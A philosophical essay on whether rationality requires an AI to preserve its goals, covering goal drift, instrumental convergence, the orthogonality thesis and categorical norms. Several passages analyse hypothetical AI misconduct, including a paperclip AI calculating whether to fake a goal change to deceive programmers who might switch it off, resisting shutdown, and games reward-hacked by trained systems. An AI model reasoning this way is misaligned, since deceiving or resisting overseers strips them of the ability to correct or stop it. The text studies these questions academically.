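Southan and colleagues think that Marian is never irrational about means. She paints while she wants to paint, and when she stops she no longer wants the wall to be blue. Critics reply that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and pressing the button is a necessary means to it. They argue that failing to take that means is irrational even though she will have stopped caring about the wall by the time it is left unfinished.

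Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They grant that it would normally be irrational for someone to deprive herself now of the means she will need later. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first evening, she would still want a blue wall the next morning and would be unable to paint it. But they think the goal is an exception, because if Marian loses it, she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

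This reply seems to prove too much. Suppose a snake bites Marian on the first evening, and she refuses the antidote although she knows she will die before morning without it. She has no goals the next day, so here too there is no goal that she has then and fails to achieve. Yet if all she cares about is getting the wall painted, refusing the antidote looks like a clear failure to take a necessary means. Anyone who accepts the reply about the button must either accept it about the antidote, which would also undermine Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, or explain why losing a goal by dying is different from losing it in one's sleep.

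The critics' case is narrower than it may look, because keeping the goal is necessary only if nothing else would get the wall painted. If Marian could hire a reliable painter on the first evening and pay in advance, she could give up her goal and still get her blue wall. Similarly, a paperclip AI that had set up a fully automatic factory might lose very little by starting to bake.

The objection also depends on Marian choosing not to press the button. Suppose there is no button, and she wakes up on the second day having lost interest in the wall. She hasn't chosen a bad means to any of her ends. The axioms apply only to preferences held at one time, so an agent can satisfy them while its goals drift, as long as it never has a choice about whether they drift.

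### Caring about the wall or about one's goals

If Marian judges both days by a utility of 1 for a blue wall and 0 for an unfinished one, pressing the button has an expected utility of 1 and not pressing has 0, so expected-utility theory requires her to press. Southan and colleagues could resist this only by denying that wanting to paint the wall commits her to those utilities, so the dispute is largely about what it takes to have a goal.

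Southan and colleagues' argument fits a view on which a goal is an end that an agent intends to bring about. If her goal is to have a blue wall, leaving it unpainted counts against her only while she has that intention. Many of their critics think of a goal as more like a desire about how the world should turn out. On their view, if she now wants the wall to be blue on the second day, the fact that it would be unpainted then counts against her present choice, even if she won't mind it later.

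People seem to have attitudes of both kinds. Someone who wants soup for lunch won't usually mind if she loses her appetite at noon and eats nothing. But a father who wants his children to be safe wants this whether or not he will still want it later, and he would be horrified by a drug that made him stop caring what happened to them.

We can represent both people with utility functions. For the first, missing lunch while hungry is bad, but missing lunch with no appetite is fine. For the father, harm to his children is terrible whether or not he still cares about them. These outcomes include facts about the agent's own future desires, and none of the four axioms requires an agent to value them in one of these ways rather than the other.

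The hedonistic agent can also satisfy the axioms. It ranks whole two-day histories in a single, fixed way, according to which goal it has each day and how well the day goes by that goal. It will gladly swap its paperclip goal for a cake goal because it has, in effect, always cared about having goals that it can easily satisfy.

An AI that cares about a goal only while it has it would be strange, but Bostrom can hardly rule it out as irrational. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this man is irrational, but allows that he could be superb at prediction, planning and finding means to his ends. An AI whose concern for paperclips stops when its goal changes is no stranger than this man, and it could be just as intelligent.

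So rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, at most, when the agent has the father's kind of concern and can't achieve those goals in other ways. Developers might well build such agents, because an AI that readily let its goals lapse would be of little use on long projects. That would be a good reason to expect AI systems to protect their goals, but it would be based on what we know about the systems and their makers rather than on a requirement of rationality.

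A short-sighted agent may also have no reason to keep its goal. If the paperclip AI cares only about the paperclips it makes on day 1, it gets 10 whether or not it switches goals that night. Southan and colleagues' argument also applies to agents that plan ahead, although some critics think it shows only that goal preservation fails for short-sighted ones. Marian plans two days ahead while she has her goal, and Southan and colleagues still deny that she has to press the button.

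### A bias towards keeping random desires

Gallow treats goal preservation as a prediction about an AI with random desires. The AI first decides whether to change its desires and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If it changes its desires, it will choose a.

Suppose first that the AI cares only about which prize it gets. If it prefers a, it will get a either way and has no reason to keep or change its desires. If it prefers b, it should keep them. It is equally likely to prefer either prize, so half the time it has a reason to keep its desires, and it never has a reason to change them.

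The AI might also care whether it changes its desires, apart from how this affects whether it gets a or b. It then has three possible outcomes: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever of the first two it prefers. Gallow shows that it is more than 50% likely to keep them. If each outcome is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, the probability is two thirds, as it was for the door and the corridor.

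Keeping one's desires is like taking the corridor, so small changes to the set-up matter here too. The following figures extend Gallow's example, with each utility drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

| What happens if the AI changes its desires | Chance that it prefers to keep them |
|---|---|
| The new desires lead to a | 66.7% |
| The new desires are equally likely to lead to a or b | 70.8% |
| The AI can pick new desires that lead to a, or others that lead to b | 50% |
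| The AI can pick from ten sets of new desires and has a separate attitude to each | 16.7% |

An AI that can't predict its new desires is slightly more likely to keep the old ones, because an even chance of two results is less likely to be exceptionally good than a single certain one. But an AI that can choose its new desires quickly loses this bias as its options increase, since each additional set might lead to the result it likes best. An AI able to rewrite its own program would presumably have many sets to choose from, but it probably wouldn't have a strong and separate liking for each. An AI that cared only about the prize would still never have a reason to change.

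Gallow doesn't claim that an AI would keep its desires in every decision. He assigns no probabilities to the decisions it might face, and he thinks other influences could outweigh this one. He allows that an AI that keeps its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them. But he doesn't infer that it would be likely to attack people, who might threaten its desires in some ways and help to satisfy them in others.

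Gallow's argument also assumes that the AI judges a change by its present desires. Southan and colleagues question whether rationality requires this, so his result can't settle the issue.

### When a change serves the old goal

Even a realistic agent sometimes has reason to change its goal. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to push the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pushing the left button changes its goal to pushing the right one as many times as possible, and pushing the right button changes its goal back. If it has nine pushes and always pushes the button it currently favours, it will alternate, starting with the left, and push the left button five times. To keep its original goal throughout, it would have to avoid the left button entirely, and so would score zero by that goal.

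The example is artificial, but Bostrom lists more ordinary situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals:

- Other agents can see its goals and treat it according to what they see. An agent might miss a profitable deal, for example, if potential partners don't trust it to keep its word. It could then adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them check.
- Other agents have preferences about what its goals should be, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
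- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store or process than it is worth.

To illustrate the last case, suppose a clause in an AI's utility function has a one-in-a-million chance of ever affecting a decision, and would then improve the result by 1,000 units. Keeping the clause is worth 0.001 units on average. If the memory it takes up could produce 0.01 units elsewhere, the AI should delete the clause.

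People change their final goals too. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake later. She might want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or she might want the experience of being a parent, which she can't have without the change. Bostrom adds that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. In that case they may be correcting a belief about their values rather than changing the values themselves.

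### Bargaining with a visible goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström consider the case in which others can see an agent's goals. They imagine programmers who discover that their paperclip AI has become about as intelligent as a person. The programmers are thinking of switching it off, which would mean no more paperclips. The AI could promise to look after their interests, but it realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably realise this too. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

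Suppose the AI would make 1,000 paperclips if it kept running with only its old goal, and 500 if it divided its efforts. If the programmers will certainly switch it off unless it changes, and will certainly leave it running if it does, changing raises its expected number of paperclips from 0 to 500. But it could also pretend to have changed. If it has a 30% chance of fooling the programmers, and they switch it off when they catch it, pretending yields an expected 300 paperclips, so a real change is better. If the chance is 80%, pretending yields an expected 800 and is better than changing. The AI in the story considers pretending but decides that the programmers would be too likely to catch it.

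Miller and colleagues ask why, in such cases, an AI that could produce more paperclips by behaving differently doesn't simply do so and keep its old goal. They answer that changing the goal can itself be part of the best behaviour. They imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will kill you, and then destroy everything you value, unless your utility function changes. You can't satisfy him by acting differently, because he is looking at your utility function.

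A change of this kind therefore normally requires that the AI expects to do better by its old utility function, that it cares how others will treat it, and that they can at least partly observe its utility function. The first condition is the same test the standard argument uses: the AI judges the change by its present goal, but in these unusual cases it finds that changing serves that goal better. The theorems from Everitt and colleagues don't cover programmers who read the AI's code and respond to what they find, because the theorems assume that a modification affects the world only through the agent's later actions.

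The same reasoning can lead an agent to adopt goals that would otherwise harm it. Omohundro suggested that an AI might add a desire for revenge, even revenge that sets back its other goals, to deter attacks. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that adopts an enormous penalty for ever giving in to blackmail. Each change works only if potential attackers or blackmailers believe the AI has made it.

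Once the AI has changed, it has a reason to protect its new goal. In the story, it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to. It searches its own code for a hidden mechanism its earlier self might have left to restore the old goal. This might reassure a person who had agreed to leave it running, but only if the change was real.

How much an AI would change its goals depends on how powerful the agents around it are. Miller and colleagues think that an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason of this kind to change, and that one facing a few powerful agents would probably make some changes. If many equally powerful AIs competed fiercely, each might have to give up nearly all of its original goal to survive, and many could end up with almost the same utility function.

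They present this as a problem for a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in any given environment. A more intelligent AI might see different opportunities to bargain or deceive, so its intelligence would influence which goals it ended up with. They accept the weaker claim that almost any combination is possible in *some* environment. Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals "could in principle" be combined in this way, which seems to require only the weaker claim.

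An AI might also make the bargain without changing its goal. The AI in the story can't trust itself to keep its promise because, when the time comes, it will choose whatever produces the most paperclips. A resolute chooser, like the traveller who stuck to her plan after the coin landed heads, could promise to divide its efforts and then do so while still caring only about paperclips. If the programmers could verify that it was resolute, they would not need to ask for a new utility function.

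## Whether a categorical norm would also govern an AI's final goals

The paperclip AI judged a change of goal by how many paperclips would result, because it had no other standard. If rationality includes norms about which final goals to have, those norms provide another standard, and an agent that cares only about paperclips might violate it. Expected-utility theory contains no such norms. But anyone who thinks the theory binds every agent, whatever it wants, may find it harder to deny that other norms do too.

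### From one categorical norm to others

A common objection to moral norms is that nobody could have a reason to do something unless it served an end of theirs. Jaquet (2023), in *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory*, defends a view built on this objection. On this view, the judgement that you shouldn't set a cat on fire implies that you have a reason not to, whatever you want and whatever the local customs are. Jaquet thinks no such reasons exist and concludes that all moral judgements are false. You may have a reason to quit smoking, but only if you don't want cancer, and a reason not to speak with your mouth full, but only because of a convention about table manners.

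But if every agent has reason to satisfy the independence axiom, that reason doesn't depend on a convention or on what the agent wants, so it is the kind that Jaquet rejects. Anyone who accepts it needs a different objection to morality from Jaquet's. As Finlay states this parity argument, once we acknowledge one command of pure reason, we have no principled ground for doubting that there could be others. Hampton argued this way from instrumental reasons, and Finlay avoids the conclusion only by denying that there is a means-end norm.

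The argument removes an objection but doesn't support any particular norm. Finding life on a distant planet would refute the claim that life can't exist outside the Earth, but it wouldn't show that there is life on Mars. Someone who accepts the axioms as categorical still needs a separate argument that every agent ought to care about people, or about its own future.

A similar argument starts from prudence. The philosopher Guy Fletcher thinks that some things are undeniably good or bad for people, and that these facts are as hard to reduce to ordinary natural facts as moral ones are. He imagines that people on Earth call something good for a person when it gives her the most pleasure, while people on a twin planet do so when it best satisfies her informed preferences. The two populations seem to disagree rather than just use the words differently, so "good for her" can't mean either of these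 things. Jaquet replies that even if this is right, reasons of prudence may still depend on desires. For example, Jaquet says, someone who planned to get cancer would have no reason to stop smoking.

Bedke (2010) argues in *Might All Normativity Be Queer?* that if reasons are too strange to exist, this counts equally against moral reasons, reasons to form true beliefs and Humean reasons to pursue one's ends. The same distinction limits this argument, which is a problem for people who find all reasons strange but not for people who object only to reasons that don't depend on desires. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) discusses a parity argument that starts from norms about belief, and concludes that parity arguments have little force for people who already doubt all categorical norms. Jaquet could give that answer, but someone who regards the axioms as categorical can't.

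Even Jaquet's account of reasons may contain something close to a categorical norm. On this account, which Jaquet takes from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you have a reason to do whatever you would advise yourself to do if you were fully informed and deliberated flawlessly. The advice depends on your desires, but the standard of flawless deliberation presumably doesn't. If flawless deliberation has to satisfy independence, the second traveller's ideal adviser will tell her to change one of her preferences about Cardiff and Bangkok, even if she wants to keep both.

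### Norms that add no ends

Defenders of expected utility can reply that coherence is a special case, because the axioms forbid combinations of preferences without giving anyone a new goal. In the same way, a rule against believing both that it is raining and that it isn't doesn't settle whether it is raining. The sugar drinker could satisfy completeness and transitivity with any of thirteen rankings, whereas a norm that everyone should look after their health would favour some of those rankings over others. An AI that would rather turn people into paperclips than leave them alive can satisfy all the axioms, so if its preference is irrational, it must violate some other norm.

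This reply assumes that reason can compare an agent's attitudes with one another but can't assess a single attitude by itself. It doesn't assume that all reasons come from desires. One could therefore consistently accept categorical norms of coherence and reject categorical norms about ends. Korsgaard would disagree, since she thinks that norms about means depend on norms about ends.

But the distinction between coherence and ends is less sharp than it looks. Broome's limit on redescribing outcomes makes transitivity a real constraint only by ruling out some individual preferences, such as preferring an apple at one minute to an apple at another for no reason. Anyone who adopts this limit accepts that reason can assess a single preference. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays seems to make much the same mistake as the fruit trader, because both treat a mere difference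 in time as important.

A norm against caring only about paperclips would need much more argument. The fruit trader treats an unimportant difference as important. To criticise the AI for killing people, we would have to show that it ignores something every agent has reason to care about, but Broome's limit doesn't require anyone to care about anything in particular.

### The orthogonality thesis

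Even if there are categorical norms about ends, a highly intelligent AI might not follow them. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

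Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding means to ends, because he wants to predict what AI systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without meeting some fuller standard of rationality. His orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. A superintelligence might be superb at finding means to its ends but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts fully.

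Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or its mind might be so alien that it contains nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

The thesis is only about what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent too impractical to build. But we can't infer from the possibility of such agents how likely developers are to build one.

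### A superintelligence that reflects on its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that Bostrom's narrow sense of intelligence creates a problem for the argument that AI could destroy humanity. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
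3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" then has a different meaning in each. Premise 1 concerns general intelligence, which people have and a superintelligence would have to a much greater degree. Premise 2 concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If so, the premises don't support the conclusion.

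Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and might decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a young child might let the child win, because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it.

Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it can think beyond the chessboard, about its power supply and the people who might unplug it. A program that considered only the chessboard would be harmless however well it played. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can think beyond the game would not also question whether winning at chess is worth so much.

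They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the standard story, this system can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly can't work out that some things matter more than Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them.

Their list of thoughts the system supposedly can't reach also includes the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to make its preferences coherent *because* it recognises coherence as a categorical norm would therefore have to explain why it would recognise that norm but none about ends. Omohundro doesn't face this problem, because the systems he describes remove incoherence to avoid losing things they already value.

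Müller and Cannon consider several ways to rescue the argument. One is that nobody can really reflect on goals, because any comparison of two utility functions must rely on a third. They reply that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They add that if no goal were better than any other, people who warn of catastrophe could only mean that it would be bad by their own ethics. They still think that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

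### Whether the AI would want better goals

Häggström (2021) answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goals. The paperclip AI might consider whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems, but it would judge this by its present goal, and so would nearly always keep that goal.

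In his reply to the Go player example, Häggström says that "can't reach a thought" might mean either that the AI can't consider the thought or that it can't accept it. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can, but it wouldn't accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing everyone has negative utility" means that killing everyone would lead to fewer wins at Go, it is false whenever the number of wins stays the same. If it means that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments more often, the AI can agree that it is true and still not care.

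This answer depends on the AI judging its goals by the goals it already has. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't rise above its narrow concern with paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal would always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. Finlay treats the smoker who lights another cigarette in a similar way, since in both cases we can redescribe the original goal whenever the agent departs from it. Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

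Southan and colleagues would also question the answer, since they deny that rationality about means requires an agent to keep its goals. But their view doesn't help Müller and Cannon much, because an AI that may give up making paperclips without being irrational may take up making cakes just as easily as acting ethically.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that Müller and Cannon's objection confuses moral reasoning with moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do without wanting to do it. In a summary of the article, Dung adds that a superintelligence would usually have a reason to keep its existing goal, just as someone who wants her football team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side.

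People revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung suggests that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems doubtful, because people rethink their careers and causes, which they don't pursue only to satisfy such drives. Dung's other suggestion, that AI systems may differ from people, is more plausible, but whether they do depends on how developers make them.

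The philosopher Peter Railton suggests, partly on the basis of evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence. It might then be hard to remove the first ability from an AI without damaging its general intelligence. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which claims only that high intelligence can be combined with terrible goals. But if Railton is right and responding to ethical features includes caring about them, a superintelligence with terrible goals would be much less likely.

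Dung offers some evidence on the other side from reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to collect almost any kind of reward very well. Systems that play video games often collect rewards in ways their designers did not intend, for example by moving in circles forever. Their skill at getting rewards does not make them tend to prefer a more sensible goal. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of the much wider range of abilities that a superintelligence would need, such as the ability to run a company, which a system might not learn from a game that rewards moving in circles.

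### Recognising a norm and acting on it

A norm can bind an agent that never complies with it. If it is categorically wrong to kill people for their raw materials, it is wrong for the paperclip AI too, even if the AI does it anyway. To infer good behaviour from a norm, we need to know whether an AI that recognised the norm would also act on it.

Häggström allows that his reply would fail if three claims were all true: there is an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it has to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true. According to Dung, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism in a 2020 survey. In the same survey, about 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate, and 45% favoured externalism,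 on which someone can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it.

Philosophers usually apply these views to morality, but we can also apply them to norms of rationality. Suppose an AI can explain independence and why the second traveller violates it, but has similar preferences itself. Its training never rewarded it for changing them, so it isn't motivated to.

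| View | What it implies about sincere judgement | How it describes this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it | The AI doesn't sincerely judge that it ought to change its preferences, whatever it writes |
| Conditional internalism | The same is true, but only of agents who meet some condition, such as being practically rational | The AI may judge this sincerely, but then it doesn't meet the condition |
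| Externalism | Sincere judgement needn't bring any motivation | The AI may judge this sincerely and not care |

On all three views, the AI can keep its preferences. Dung makes this point about morality by considering amoralists, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people can exist, and deny only that amoralists make genuine moral judgements. They can likewise accept that a superintelligence might state that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips.

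Internalism, as Dung understands it, is about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't imply that learning ethics will make an agent good. Häggström's Tall Order requires the stronger claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to have moral motivation and that nothing would override it. An AI that cared a little about doing what it ought to do but far more about making paperclips would still make paperclips.

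Developers who reward an AI for success encourage it to follow the means-end rule, whether or not it recognises the rule as a norm. A capable AI has to follow the rule most of the time, because one that behaved like Ann with the stove would never get anything done. Rewarding success doesn't encourage good final goals in the same way, so developers would have to aim for those separately.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further and argues that optimisation-based systems, including language models trained with human feedback, can't respond to norms at all. One of Sarma's conditions for responding to norms is that an agent must treat some boundaries as constraints it will never trade against anything else. The continuity axiom forbids such constraints, so if Sarma is right, an agent that perfectly satisfied the axioms of expected utility couldn't respond to any norm,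 including the axioms themselves. But the condition seems too strict. People who take promises seriously will still break one to save a life, and we don't conclude that they can't respond to the norm of keeping promises.

### What the arguments about risk need

The argument that AI could be catastrophic doesn't depend on a categorical norm. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares instrumental goals to refuelling a car. Drivers have different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel at some point. We can predict this without supposing that rationality requires every agent to refuel. The supplement argues that a superintelligence with strange goals would threaten people because it was indifferent to them.

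That argument requires an AI to be good at achieving its goals, to have goals that conflict with ours, and to care too little about what happens to us. An AI could meet all three conditions while violating independence. Rhoda, who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, could seize a power station as effectively as an expected-utility maximiser. And an AI that maximised expected utility perfectly might be harmless if it cared enough about people. The argument also requires the strong form of instrumental convergence that Thorstad finds unsupported, but a categorical norm wouldn't establish it, because the norm doesn't determine the AI's utilities.

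Bostrom mentions two other ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, neither of which relies on a claim about what rationality requires. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they chose, and if they copy a person's brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives.

The hope that a superintelligence would reason its way to better goals also depends on the prediction that it would realise it ought to have those goals and then adopt them. Häggström treats the possibility that it would do so as a reason to lower the estimated risk, but not to zero. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true should then put the risk at 0.7 × 10% = 7%.

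Even that may be too optimistic, because the correct morality might not favour our survival. Bostrom has considered that the right thing to do may be to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and human brains are unlikely to be the best design. He suggested a compromise in which it would leave us the Milky Way.
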